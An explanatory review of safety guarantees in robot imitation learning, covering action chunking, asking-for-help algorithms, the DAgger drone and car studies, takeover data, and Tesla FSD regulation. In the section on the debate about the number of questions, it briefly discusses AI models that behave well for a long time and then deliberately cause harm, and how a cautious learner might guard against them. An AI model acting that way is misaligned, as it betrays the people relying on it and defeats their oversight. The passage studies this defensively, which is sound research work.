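In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) developed this idea into two remedies that need no rollouts by the novice during training.

The first method, action chunking, applies to systems that settle down without feedback from the policy, such as an arm whose built-in controller tracks position commands. The policy carries out a chunk of several actions without checking the state again. During the chunk it can't respond wrongly to its own errors, and the system damps them. Suppose errors shrink by 10 per cent per step and each new chunk can enlarge the remaining error fivefold. A chunk of 16 steps reduces an error to 19 per cent of its original size, so even after the enlargement it is smaller than it was at the start. Zhang and colleagues proved that, with long enough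 chunks, the policy's error when it controls the robot is at most a constant multiple of its error on the recorded demonstrations, however long the task.

Chunking is less suitable for a car, because a heading error carries the car further off course until someone corrects it. Chunking also delays reactions, since a car that commits to one second of actions at 15 metres per second travels 15 metres before it uses a new image.

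For systems that may be unstable, Zhang and colleagues add noise to the expert's commands and record the intended actions, as DART does. But they keep the noise at one fixed size, equal in all directions, and collect all the data before training. Some demonstrations must stay free of noise because, in a nonlinear system, noise shifts the average path. A policy trained only on shifted paths can keep an error of order σ⁴, where σ is the size of the noise, no matter how many demonstrations it has. The noisy demonstrations work because the noise pushes the robot furthest in the directions where small errors grow most. The theory assumes that the expert and the system are smooth and that the expert can recover from small disturbances.

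In simulation, this simple noise matched more elaborate methods on HalfCheetah and was more reliable than DAgger or DART on a humanoid. Laskey and colleagues had found that equal noise in all directions worked badly, but they fixed its standard deviation at 1 without tuning it, so the two results may differ mainly because of the amount of noise.

### Where the theories disagree

The theorems of Foster, Simchowitz and Zhang and their colleagues do not contradict one another. They make different assumptions about the actions, the system and the data:

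| Setting | Growth of error with ordinary recordings | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matches possible, one policy for all steps, deterministic expert in the policy class | Linear in T | Interaction brings no general improvement |
| As above, but an unrelated policy for each step | Up to T² | Interaction, if u is small |
| Continuous actions, system settles by itself | Can be exponential for smooth policies without memory | Action chunking |
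| Continuous actions, system may be unstable | Can be exponential for every method | Noisy demonstrations or interaction |

We don't yet know how closely real robots resemble the worst cases. Foster and colleagues cloned an expert for a simulated two-legged walker with continuous actions, although their theory for exact matches does not cover such actions well. The clone's shortfall, as a share of the expert's reward, did not grow with the length of the run. Exponential growth is therefore possible with continuous actions but not inevitable.

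Researchers disagree about why chunking works. Zhang and colleagues attribute its benefit to stability, and found that chunking helped in a simulated tool-hanging task even when the policy saw the full state. Zeng and colleagues think that chunks mainly make up for a policy's lack of memory. A human demonstrator may pause for a second before inserting a part. A policy that sees only the last two images can't tell how long it has been waiting, and may wait forever unless it executes a chunk of actions that extends past the pause.

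To test this, Zeng and colleagues trained policies on demonstrations from scripted experts whose actions depended only on what the policy could see. With at least 200 demonstrations, policies did best when they checked the state after every action, and longer chunks made them worse. When the expert in the furniture task was given human-like pauses and repeated movements, chunks of intermediate length worked best again. With only 100 demonstrations, the best chunk length was four actions even for the expert without pauses, which supports Zhang and colleagues' explanation for cases where data are scarce. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the tool-hanging result also came from a small dataset, or from an expert that succeeded only about 70 per cent of the time, since keeping only the successful demonstrations could have made the expert's behaviour seem to depend on the past.

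### Deciding whether the novice should drive

Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that a designer can check how a robot fails before accepting the risk of letting the novice drive. Three rounds of HG-DAgger did not fix policies that kept lining up a part without inserting it, because the expert's corrections contained the same pauses and repetitions. Longer memory worked better. With 1,000 demonstrations from the expert that paused, policies that replanned frequently and remembered 12 to 20 images reached 93.2 per cent success, compared with 90.6 per cent for the best policy with two images. Letting the novice drive is therefore unlikely to help a robot that hesitates or repeats itself, but a robot that drifts off course and can't return needs recovery data.

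For an arm with a reliable position controller, the designer can first try ordinary demonstrations with action chunking or a longer memory. A drone or walking robot can fall quickly after a small error, so recovery examples matter more. But noisy demonstrations, a planner or a simulator can supply many of them before the novice controls any hardware. The noise added to demonstrations should be small enough for the expert to correct at every point on the route.

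These substitutes are weakest when the novice's errors don't resemble small disturbances. A drone that mistakes a glass door for an opening will fly steadily towards it. Random noise would almost never take the expert there, and a simulator without glass doors would not reveal the mistake. The theoretical case for interaction is also stronger when the policy cannot represent the expert, as Spencer and colleagues argued, or when the expert often errs, as in the work of Sriraman and colleagues. In such cases a designer may have good reason to let the novice drive, at low speed and with a supervisor or filter that can stop it in time.

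## Can safety be guaranteed from the first step of learning?

A designer who lets the novice control the robot wants a during-training guarantee, which limits the total harm throughout learning. DAgger's theorem limits an average, which is a much weaker guarantee when a single accident is irreversible. If a robot takes 10,000 steps with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe at each, its chance of avoiding catastrophe on all of them is 0.99 to the power 10,000, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If the chance of catastrophe is one in a hundred million per step, the robot avoids it on all 10,000 steps 99.99 per cent of the time.

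A no-regret algorithm needs only sublinear regret, meaning that its total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, T. If the total grows as √T, it is 100 after 10,000 steps, an average of 0.01 per step. After 100 million steps the average falls to 0.0001, but the total rises to 10,000. If each unit of regret is a catastrophe, the robot needs subconstant regret, meaning that the total tends to zero as T grows, as 1/√T does. Because a longer run can't undo risks already taken, the learner can achieve this only by planning for the length of the run and taking more care from the start when the run will be long.

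### The chance of surviving the whole run

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, built a theory around this stricter goal. At each step the learner sees an input xₜ and either acts or asks the expert, whose action the robot then carries out. Write μₜ(x, y) for the chance that action y avoids a catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened yet. The chance of surviving the whole run is the product of these numbers, and the regret is

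R = ∏ μₜ(xₜ, expert's action) − ∏ μₜ(xₜ, learner's action).

If the expert would survive with probability 0.99 and the learner survives with probability 0.90, the regret is 0.09.

The learner never observes μ, just as a driver who overtakes on a blind bend and meets nobody doesn't find out how likely a crash was. The learner's only feedback is the expert's action when it asks for help, and the number of requests must be sublinear so that the robot gradually becomes self-sufficient.

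To learn anything about inputs it has not asked about, the learner needs some link between one input and another. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization":

|μₜ(x, π⋆(x)) − μₜ(x, π⋆(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

If the learner uses the action that the expert chose at a nearby input x′, the extra risk is at most a constant L times the distance between x′ and the learner's current input.

### Why asking less and less can be fatal

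This assumption alone is not enough to guarantee safety. Plaut and colleagues proved that for any learner whose number of questions grows sublinearly in T, there are problems in which the expert is certain to survive but the learner's probability of surviving tends to 0 as T grows, so the regret tends to 1.

The construction uses random inputs between 0 and 1 and two actions, and it divides the interval into f equal sections. In each section, one action is always safe, while the other's risk rises from zero at the edges to L/2f in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the always-safe action can change from one section to the next without breaking the assumption. The learner therefore can't use an answer from one section to infer which action is always safe in another.

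With a million steps, 1,000 questions, 10,000 sections and L = 1, the learner can ask in at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the rest and chooses the dangerous action about 450,000 times. Each wrong choice carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but these risks add up to about 11.25, so the chance of survival is e⁻¹¹·²⁵, or roughly 1 in 77,000.

The number of sections has to lie between the number of questions and the number of steps. With a million sections, each wrong action would be so mild that even a learner that was always wrong would survive more than 60 per cent of the time. With fewer than 1,000 sections, the learner could ask a question in every one.

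### Asking when the input is unfamiliar

The construction depends on an expert whose policy can become more and more complicated as the run gets longer. Plaut and colleagues next assume that the expert's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. One measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. Policies that divide a plane with a straight line can do this for three points but not for four, so their VC dimension is 3. The inputs must also be reasonably spread out. (If they may arrive in any order an adversary likes, the class has to satisfy a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension.)

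Their algorithm combines Hedge, a standard method of online learning, with a rule about distance:

1. Draw up a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class, and give each the same weight.
2. At each step, ask the expert with a fixed probability p, whatever the input. Every policy that would have acted differently loses weight.
3. Otherwise pick a policy at random, favouring those with more weight, and see which action it proposes.
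4. Among the stored inputs for which the expert chose that same action, find the nearest. If it is further away than a threshold r, ask the expert and store the answer.
5. If it is close enough, carry out the proposed action.

Step 4 resembles the doubt-based gates, which have no such proof. In the proof, the weights keep the number of wrong actions to the order of Trⁿ, where n is the number of dimensions of the input, and the distance rule keeps the extra risk of each wrong action below Lr. The total extra risk is therefore of order Trⁿ⁺¹. Choosing r = T^(−2/(2n+1)) makes this T^(−1/(2n+1)), which is subconstant. The number of questions is then of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), which is sublinear.

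Both exponents get worse quickly as n grows. The table omits constants and logarithms, and uses L = 1 and a million steps. The last column gives the run length needed for the total extra risk to fall to 0.01.

| Dimensions | Wrong actions | Extra risk of each | Total extra risk | Questions | Steps needed for 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 10⁶ |
| 2 | 16 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 251,000 | 10¹⁰ |
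| 5 | 3.5 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 534,000 | 10²² |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 720,000 | 10⁴² |

In ten dimensions, under the theory, the learner could ask up to 720,000 questions in a million steps and still face an extra risk of up to about one half. It would actually ask about that many, because the algorithm's formula for p gives 0.72 with these settings, so it asks at random at 72 per cent of steps, however familiar the input. For a seven-joint arm, which has 14 dimensions, halving the risk would take a run 2²⁹, or about 500 million, times as long.

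### When the novice's mistakes change what comes next

The regret above compares the learner and the expert on the inputs the learner met. If the learner steers a car to a point where it can no longer stop in time, the expert's chance of avoiding a crash from there is also zero, so the crash adds nothing to the regret. The guarantee covers this case only if entering a state from which a crash is unavoidable counts as the catastrophe. The theory also measures only survival, so a robot that never moved could do perfectly well.

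Plaut and colleagues left open whether a learner could earn a high reward in a single attempt with irreversible actions. A year later, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) showed that it can, in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They compare the learner's run with a separate run by the expert from the same starting state, without resets. If the expert earns about 1 per step and a wrecked robot earns nothing, a 10 per cent chance of a wreck in the first few steps adds about 0.1T to the expected regret over T steps. Sublinear regret therefore rules out a chance of early disaster that stays fixed as T grows. It does not rule this out in DAgger's theorem, because each rollout starts afresh.

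The proof splits the lost reward into the loss from taking worse actions in the states the learner reaches and the loss from reaching worse states. Borrowing an action from a nearby state changes the distribution of the next state only slightly, and the sum of these changes over the run tends to zero as T grows. The total reward is at most T, so the total loss is at most T + 1 times a quantity that tends to zero, which makes the loss sublinear in T.

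The lost reward and the number of questions are now both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With ten dimensions and a million steps, each is about 534,000, so the robot could ask for help at more than half of all steps and still lose more than half of the reward. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest giving the learner demonstrations before it starts, so that it need not cover the whole input space with questions.

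### Acting only as the expert might

An earlier theory does without distances between inputs. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, point out that earlier formal work on imitation assumed an environment that restarts, like a driver who gets a new car after every crash. Their novice has one continuous life. It starts with a list of models of the expert, which may be infinite, and gives each a prior weight. The true expert's weight is w. Each step then works as follows:

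1. Update the weights by Bayes' rule, using only the actions the expert chose.
2. Keep the plausible models. A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all heavier models.
3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. The novice takes the action with that probability.
4. These minimum probabilities add up to less than 1 if the models disagree. With the leftover probability, ask the expert to act.

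Suppose one model predicts that the expert will steer left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, and another predicts 0.6 and 0.4. The minimum probability is 0.6 for left and 0.1 for right, so the novice asks the expert with probability 0.3. If a third model gives right a probability of 1, the minimum for left falls to zero and the novice asks with probability 0.9.

If the true model is among the plausible ones, the novice alone never takes an action with a higher probability than the expert would. Asking the expert can raise the combined probability a little. If the first of the two models above is the true expert, the robot goes right with probability 0.1 from the novice's decision plus 0.3 × 0.1 from the expert's, for a total of 0.13. In general, a step with query probability θ makes any action at most 1 + θ times as likely as under the expert. These factors multiply over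 a run, so a bound on the questions also limits how much more likely a bad event can become. If the expert would never take an action, its minimum probability across the plausible models is zero, so the robot never takes it either.

Cohen and colleagues proved three results that together make this a during-training guarantee:

- The true model remains plausible throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w.
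- The expected sum of θ³ over an infinite run is at most s = |A|α⁻³(24/w + 12), where |A| is the number of actions. The novice may go on asking forever, but less and less often. For example, θ could fall as 1/√t, which means about 2,000 questions in the first million steps.
- If an event has probability P under the expert, its probability over t steps of learning (with the true model still plausible) is at most roughly t²s/[ln(t²s/27P)]³. This tends to zero as P does, though very slowly.

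### How loose are these bounds?

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with an expert who recommends restaurants to three clients of a travel agency. Each recommendation answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each of the 12 pairs of client and question, the expert says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3¹², or about 531,000, possible models of the expert. A client quits once the recommendations make some other set of preferences 100 times as likely as the client's own.

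In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the novice asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. It asked at 1.5 per cent of all steps, or for about 4 per cent of recommendations, since a client wanted a recommendation at only three steps in eight. The novice was still cautious after 1,000 steps of one run, when the plausible models assigned a particular recommendation probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44 and it used the lowest.

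The theorem's guarantee is far weaker than what the novice achieved. With 17 actions, α = 10⁻¹⁴ and equal prior weights, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The sum of cubed probabilities that s bounds could not have exceeded 32,768 in a run of 32,768 steps. Since a cubed probability is never larger than the probability itself, the sum was probably below 487. The resulting bound on the number of questions is s^(1/3)T^(2/3), which is smaller than T only when T exceeds s, so it is uninformative until the novice has taken about 2 × 10⁵⁰ steps.

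The third result has the same problem. For this run, its bound falls below 1 only for events whose probability under the expert is less than about e to the power −6 × 10¹⁹. That makes it useless for an accident that a careful driver has once in a million hours. The guarantee is much stronger for things the expert would never do. These can happen only if the true model stops being plausible, and the chance of that is at most α/w, or about 5 in a billion here.

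Demonstrations before learning starts would help, because they raise the weight of the true model. If they left almost no doubt about which model is true, w would be close to 1 and α could be 0.01. With 17 actions, s would then be about 600 million. At five decisions per second, the bound on the number of questions would become informative after nearly four years of driving.

### The debate about the number of questions

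Michael Cohen presented an early version of this work on the AI Alignment Forum in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). The discussion concerned AI models that predict well for a long time and then deliberately cause harm, but the arithmetic also applies to a robot's unintended mistakes. Paul Christiano described a hard case with N models and N decisions. In most of the decisions, one wrong model disagrees with all the others. In a single decision, which nobody can identify in advance, the true model is the one that disagrees, and all the others propose the same disastrous action. A cautious learner has to ask every time, so the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w.

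Cohen agreed that no method could do better in this case and said that his own bound was worse. The bound grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴, since α must be smaller than w. But he thought the case unrealistic, because wrong models usually make many mistakes early on. If every answer eliminated half of the remaining models, about 19 questions would single out one of the 531,000 models in the restaurant example. He had no theorem to support this argument, which is about typical models.

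Vanessa Kosoy replied by sketching a better bound for two actions and an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. Let δ be a lower limit on the true model's weight and ε an upper limit on the combined weight of all dangerous models. The learner takes an action if the models predicting it outweigh those predicting the other action by more than ε, or if all remaining models predict it. Otherwise it asks the expert. While the combined weight of the remaining models is much more than ε, each answer removes about half of it. After that, each answer removes at least one model, so the total number of questions is of order log(1/ε) + ε/δ. With ε at one in a thousand and δ at one in a million, that is about 1,000 questions instead of a million. Christiano accepted the argument but thought ε/δ might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more for very capable AI systems.

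Computation is another obstacle. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe the cautious novice as intractable in its general form and say that how to approximate it is an open question. An ensemble of networks, like the one in EnsembleDAgger, seems a natural substitute for the set of plausible models, but five networks trained on the same data can easily miss a relevant possibility. Cohen and colleagues call using an ensemble a possible step in the right direction, but are reluctant to endorse it where catastrophes can happen unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities.

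### Stopping, or handing over when the outlook worsens

Two papers from 2026 change what the learner does when it is unsure. In *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026), the learner stops instead of asking the expert. It trains on recordings of the expert in one environment and then acts in another, for example on icy roads after training on dry ones. Its recordings from the second environment include the states the expert visited but not the expert's actions.

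Many policies may match all the labelled recordings but act differently on ice. The program, called SeqRejectron, runs one of them and selects a small group of the others as validators. The robot stops as soon as any validator would act differently from the policy being run. Goel and colleagues prove that the policy then rarely stops in the original environment and does almost as well as the expert in the new one until it stops. Deterministic policies need on the order of log|Π|/ε² recordings of each kind, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and ε limits both the chance of stopping and the excess cost. The length of the run doesn't matter if a crash is the only cost.

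For a million candidates and 95 per cent confidence, the explicit bound requires about 2 million recordings of each kind and up to 840 validators to bring both quantities down to 10 per cent. The guarantee also does not cover what happens after the stop. A car can pull over, but a drone that stops operating in mid-air falls. A robot that stops too late to avoid a collision still meets the condition.

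Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, want the learner to outperform its experts. Their agent maximises reward and treats a huge loss as possible, although the real rewards are never negative. After a long spell of good rewards, it estimates that trying anything new could lose far more than it could gain. If its predicted reward drops below a threshold, it hands control to a safe expert. The paper builds on Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), which described a pessimistic agent that asks for help less and less often but gave no rate for its learning.

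Ebtekar and Cohen prove that regret against the best expert grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), and that the agent's own choices are never the first to trigger a danger that a short program could recognise. The agent also hands control to an expert at random times so that it can learn. With a discount factor of 0.99, the schedule for these random handovers still leaves an expert in control about 70 per cent of the time after a million steps, not counting handovers for safety.

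The table compares these guarantees with DAgger's.

| Guarantee | What it limits | Over what period | Main assumptions | Demands on the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | The novices' average loss, and so the best novice's loss | Many rollouts, with a reset after each | Strongly convex loss; some policy does well in the states visited | A label at every step |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Extra chance of catastrophe | All T steps of one run | Expert in a known, limited class; local generalization | Order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) questions |
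| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Reward lost relative to a separate run by the expert | All T steps, no resets | The same, with irreversible actions allowed | Order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) questions |
| Cohen and colleagues | Chance of events that are unlikely under the expert | All steps, no resets | True expert among the models; a suitable α | Order T^(2/3) questions, with an enormous constant |
| Goel and colleagues | Extra cost before stopping | Each run, up to the stop | Expert among the candidates; stopping is safe | Recordings only |

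### Would the assumptions hold on a robot?

Unlike safety filters, these theories need no model of how the robot moves, but they make a strong assumption about the expert, who has to be among the models or policies that the learner considers. A human driver checks the mirrors and listens for sirens, so a policy that sees only the forward camera image may be unable to reproduce what the driver does. If every model the learner considers is wrong in the same way, the models agree with one another, which leaves no probability of asking the expert, and the novice makes the mistake. DAgger's guarantee still holds with a poor policy class, because its bound includes the error. Cohen and colleagues concede that some mismatch is inevitable and hope that a close approximation would be enough, but they don't prove it. Goel and colleagues extend their result to an expert outside the class, with guarantees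 that weaken gradually as the mismatch grows.

Local generalization is plausible for many movements. Where a driver switches from passing a tree on the left to passing it on the right, both options are about equally safe, so copying the wrong one does little harm. Local generalization is less plausible for camera images. A red light and a green light differ in a few pixels, and copying "drive on" from one image to the other could be fatal. A better description of the scene would put these two situations far apart. The learner doesn't need to know that description, but it needs accurate distances to its stored inputs. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. If any disagreement with the expert is immediately fatal, as beside a sheer drop, local generalization fails. Plaut and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that in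 such cases no learner can become both safe and self-sufficient in general, even with a simple policy class.

The expert must also be safe, because every bound is relative to what the expert would have done. The person who drove alone in the H-DSAC study had collisions, so a novice with zero regret relative to that driver could have just as many. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to attempt an application that has no reliably safe expert.

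Finally, the theories in which the learner asks for help assume that the expert answers within the same step. Trained test drivers take 0.83 seconds on average to respond, which is about four steps at five decisions per second, and the robot would need something safe to do while it waits. A car at speed can't pause, so it would need a backup manoeuvre that a safety filter had already checked. The guarantee would then depend on the filter's model of the car as well as on the expert.

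## On which robots does training-time safety matter, and how are they trained now?

No theory yet gives a practical guarantee for a real robot's first steps, so developers have to judge how much harm an unguarded learning phase could do. Four tests help:

1. Can someone reset a failed rollout cheaply, as DAgger's theory assumes?
2. Could a failure hurt bystanders or a patient?
3. Can the expert override the novice before harm becomes unavoidable?
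4. Does a faithful simulator exist? If so, most of the failures can happen there.

A good result on one test can make up for bad results on the others. For example, if the robot is easy to reset and nobody is nearby, a slow override wastes only time and spare parts. The answers below are rough because they depend on the task as well as the robot.

| Robot | Cheap reset? | People exposed? | Override in time? | Faithful simulator? |
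|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light drone in a forest | Usually | Few | Often, at walking pace | Poor for camera images of foliage |
| Model car on a closed track | Usually, but repairs can be slow | No | Sometimes | Partly |
| Car on public roads | No | Yes | Often, but not always | Partly |
| Arm at a workbench | Yes | Only the operator | Yes, if the arm can pause | Weak for contact |
| Household robot | Sometimes | Yes | Depends on the task | Weak for contact |
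| Surgical robot | No | The patient | It can stop, but not undo a cut | Weak for living tissue |
| Walking robot | Not always, after a fall | Only if people are close | Rarely | Often good |

### The forest drone

The drone that Ross and colleagues trained with DAgger met most of these criteria because it was light and cheap and flew slowly on a tether. They trained one controller in a park and another in dense forest, each with three rounds of DAgger.

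| | Park | Dense forest |
|---|---|---|
| Density | One tree per 12 × 12 m | One tree per 3 × 3 m |
| Speed | 1 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Flight during training | 1 km | 1.2 km |
| Distance per failure, trained controller | About 50 m | About 40 m |
| Distance per failure, human pilot | No failure in over 220 m | About 80 m |

These rates imply about 16 failures in 800 metres of test flights in the park and 10 in 400 metres in the forest. Ross and colleagues reported failure rates and causes for the training rounds, but not the total number of failures. If the novices flew 800 metres of the forest training and failed as often as the finished controller, they failed about 20 times. A failure every 40 metres was tolerable for this drone but would make a passenger car unusable, even with a supervisor.

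More rounds would not have prevented all of these failures. About 29 per cent happened because the camera's field of view was too narrow. The drone would turn away from one tree, see another, turn back and hit the first tree with its side. The novice can't learn much from the pilot's label for such a moment if the image doesn't show the tree. Ross and colleagues suggested a wider view or a memory of recent images. Another 32 per cent involved branches, leaves and other hard-to-see obstacles, which the pilot often failed to avoid too. In the dense forest, a perfect copy of the pilot would still have failed about every 80 metres.

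### The off-road car

In *Agile Autonomous Driving using End-to-End Deep Imitation Learning* (2017), Pan, Cheng and colleagues used DAgger on a faster and heavier machine. Their one-fifth-scale car weighed 22 kilograms and averaged 6 metres per second on a dirt track. They wrote that one poor decision could damage the car and lead to weeks of repairs.

The expert was a planning program that used satellite positioning and motion sensors, which together cost more than $6,000. The novice was a network that used only a camera image and the wheel speeds, from sensors costing less than $500. Pan and colleagues preferred a program to a human expert because off-road drivers rely heavily on feeling how the car responds, which they can't do while labeling images.

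Several things protected the car:

- Soft plastic tubes, not fixed to the ground, lined the track.
- A person could stop the car with a remote control or an emergency stop.
- The first novice was a behavioural clone that drove cautiously, at about 5 metres per second.
- The expert acted at 60, 36 and 21 per cent of steps in the three rounds.

The random mixing was safer here than it would be on most robots, because the car made 50 decisions per second. Even in the third round, the novice would have had unbroken control for a full second in only about one in 200 one-minute runs. At five decisions per second, the same mixing would give it a full second of control about 19 times per run.

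The emergency stop probably gave less protection than the track's soft edges. Trained test drivers take 0.83 seconds on average to react, in which time the car would travel 5 metres, and the track was only 3 metres wide. Pan and colleagues mention that crashes shifted the edges.

After each of the three rounds, the novice completed all of its test drives. Clones trained on the same amounts of data completed an average of 51, 53 and 69 per cent of the planned driving time. Each figure is imprecise because it comes from three drives of up to one minute, but the gap is large.

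The training rounds are harder to assess because Pan and colleagues don't report how many rollouts they stopped just before a crash and left out of the data. Stopping them made the car safer, but the novice lost the examples of what to do just before a crash.

### How supervised cars learn from takeovers

A car on public roads does badly on the first two tests, so developers start with a model that already drives well rather than a second-round DAgger novice. They sell it as a driver-assistance system and collect data when the driver takes over. The model stays fixed while the car drives, and engineers later retrain it and send out a new version. Each software release therefore resembles one round of HG-DAgger with thousands of supervisors. Gao and colleagues note that a retrained model needs validation before its release, a step that DAgger's basic loop does not include.

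Ren and colleagues improved a Chinese driving system with 11,162 recorded takeovers. When a driver or safety tester intervenes, the car saves the 30 seconds before and after, including the sensor data, the model's plans and the person's correction. About 36 per cent of the takeovers in the raw logs concerned navigation (such as a missed right turn), 34 per cent lane changes and 22 per cent obstacle avoidance. Many takeovers therefore corrected the car's route rather than preventing an imminent crash.

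Other projects also try to separate the useful takeovers from the rest. *DRARL* (2025) looks for the reason behind each takeover of a robotaxi. If it finds none, it treats the takeover as casual and leaves the policy unchanged. If it finds one, it trains the policy in imagined situations with the same cause. *TakeAD* (2025) first trains the policy to imitate the expert's takeovers, as DAgger does, and then to prefer the expert's behaviour. It collects the takeovers in a simulator, so nobody is put in danger.

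Ren and colleagues retrained only the part of the network that plans the car's path and tested it on scenes reconstructed from other takeovers. The table shows the percentage of scenes the car completed successfully.

| Situation | Original model | Imitating the takeovers directly | Training on revised paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 86.9 | 84.9 | 92.7 |
| Passing an obstacle despite oncoming traffic | 40.8 | 38.8 | 51.0 |
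| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 42.6 | 63.8 | 72.3 |
| Junctions | 67.7 | 74.1 | 77.3 |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 61.4 | 79.0 | 82.5 |

Direct imitation made the car slightly worse in two situations, so adding human corrections does not guarantee improvement in every situation. Even the best version failed in about half of the scenes with an obstacle and oncoming traffic. These scenes were unusually hard, though, and the other vehicles followed their recorded paths without reacting to the car.

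The reconstructed scenes partly meet the fourth test, because they let developers check a new version before it drives on a road. But the original takeovers happened in real traffic, and Ren and colleagues don't report how far the cars drove to collect these takeovers or how many ended in a collision.

### Tesla's drivers as supervisors

Tesla operates the best-known system of this kind, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The name is misleading because the driver has to watch the road throughout and remains responsible. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, describes the core of the system as a neural network that learns to imitate good human driving. Owners have driven more than 6.5 billion miles with it.

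In release notes copied in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.6*, Tesla asks drivers to select a reason after each takeover to "help Tesla improve Self-Driving", and mentions training on difficult examples from customers' cars. According to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on 'Full Self-Driving'*, a software update in April 2026 removed drivers' option to ignore the request. It stays on the screen until the driver chooses "preference", "discomfort", "navigation" or "critical", or records a voice message.

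Electrek infers that Tesla uses the answers in training, which is likely, although Tesla has not explained how it uses them. Knowing the drivers' reasons for taking over would help solve the problem that *DRARL* addresses, since a takeover out of preference should not count as a dangerous error. But some drivers told Electrek that they tap any option to clear the screen, which would produce wrong labels. The request also appears just after a takeover, when the driver most needs to look at the road.

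### What Tesla's safety figures measure

Tesla reports 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road, when its driving system is in use than when people drive Teslas manually with active safety features. These figures don't account for weather, traffic density or time of day. Drivers may use the system mainly in easier conditions, and Tesla acknowledges that this could bias the comparison.

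The figures also describe the car and its driver together. If an attentive driver prevents a crash, the network's error doesn't appear in the collision rate. Tesla attributes the low rates partly to the driver's ability to take over and to the camera that monitors the driver's attention. The rates are reasonable evidence about the risk to other road users, but they provide little evidence about how often the network alone would have crashed.

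There could be many such rescues even if the rate is low. If drivers had to prevent one collision every 100,000 miles, 6.5 billion miles would include 65,000 rescues. Electrek reported that Tesla tracks the distance between takeovers but does not publish it, so outsiders rely on a much smaller dataset that volunteers collect.

Tesla's engineers also drove 793,000 miles with the system in eight European countries, with no collisions that Tesla attributes to it. A system that caused one collision every 265,000 miles on average would have a 5 per cent chance of causing none in 793,000 miles. The result is encouraging, but company engineers are probably more alert than ordinary customers.

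The driver's attention matters because of the third test. Tesla recorded 513 million lane changes with the system in North America. In 2.5 per cent of them, the car had warned the driver about inattention within the previous seven seconds. Tesla presents this rate as a sign of high attentiveness, but it amounts to nearly 13 million lane changes. The company nevertheless asked European regulators not to require the system to hold back a manoeuvre when it detects an inattentive driver.

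### What regulators require of learned driving

In the European Union, an authority must approve a vehicle with such a system before it goes on sale, while in the United States manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the authorities check them afterwards.

Tesla argues that its network does not fit R171, the international regulation for driver-assistance systems, because R171 is written for fixed, predictable rules and the network computes a path by continuous optimisation. Tesla therefore applied for exemptions under Article 39 of the European approval rules, offering evidence that the system is at least as safe. In certain cases, the exemptions would also let the car exceed the detected speed limit to match surrounding traffic.

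The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system for use in the Netherlands in April 2026, after more than 18 months of testing. According to RDW's *Explanation of European type approval Tesla with provisional validity in the Netherlands*, drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to take over immediately. If they are repeatedly inattentive, the car temporarily blocks the system.

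RDW also warned that the American and European versions of the software are not directly comparable, which makes Tesla's North American collision figures weaker evidence for European roads. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, from June 2026, describes the authority's own evidence, which includes more than 1,000 test runs and data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe.

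In April, RDW called the system safer than other driver-assistance systems, and in June it called it "at least as safe". Both times it gave strict monitoring of the driver as the reason. Its judgement therefore applies to the network and the supervising driver together, and Tesla's figures also cover both.

After approval, RDW required monthly safety reports instead of yearly ones, and it can investigate or impose measures on Tesla. By June, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without "any relevant incidents". RDW did not explain which incidents count as relevant or report the number of takeovers.

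The rest of the European Union has not yet accepted the approval. The European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026) reported on 1 December that member states might vote on the approval on 15 December. Tesla now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving.

California has long required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements, the moments when a car leaves automated mode. But according to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, the reports exclude systems below Level 3 on the industry's scale of automation. Tesla's system is at Level 2, which requires constant human supervision, so the reports omit the cars that depend most on a person taking over. They also omit vehicles that companies operate under deployment permits rather than testing permits.

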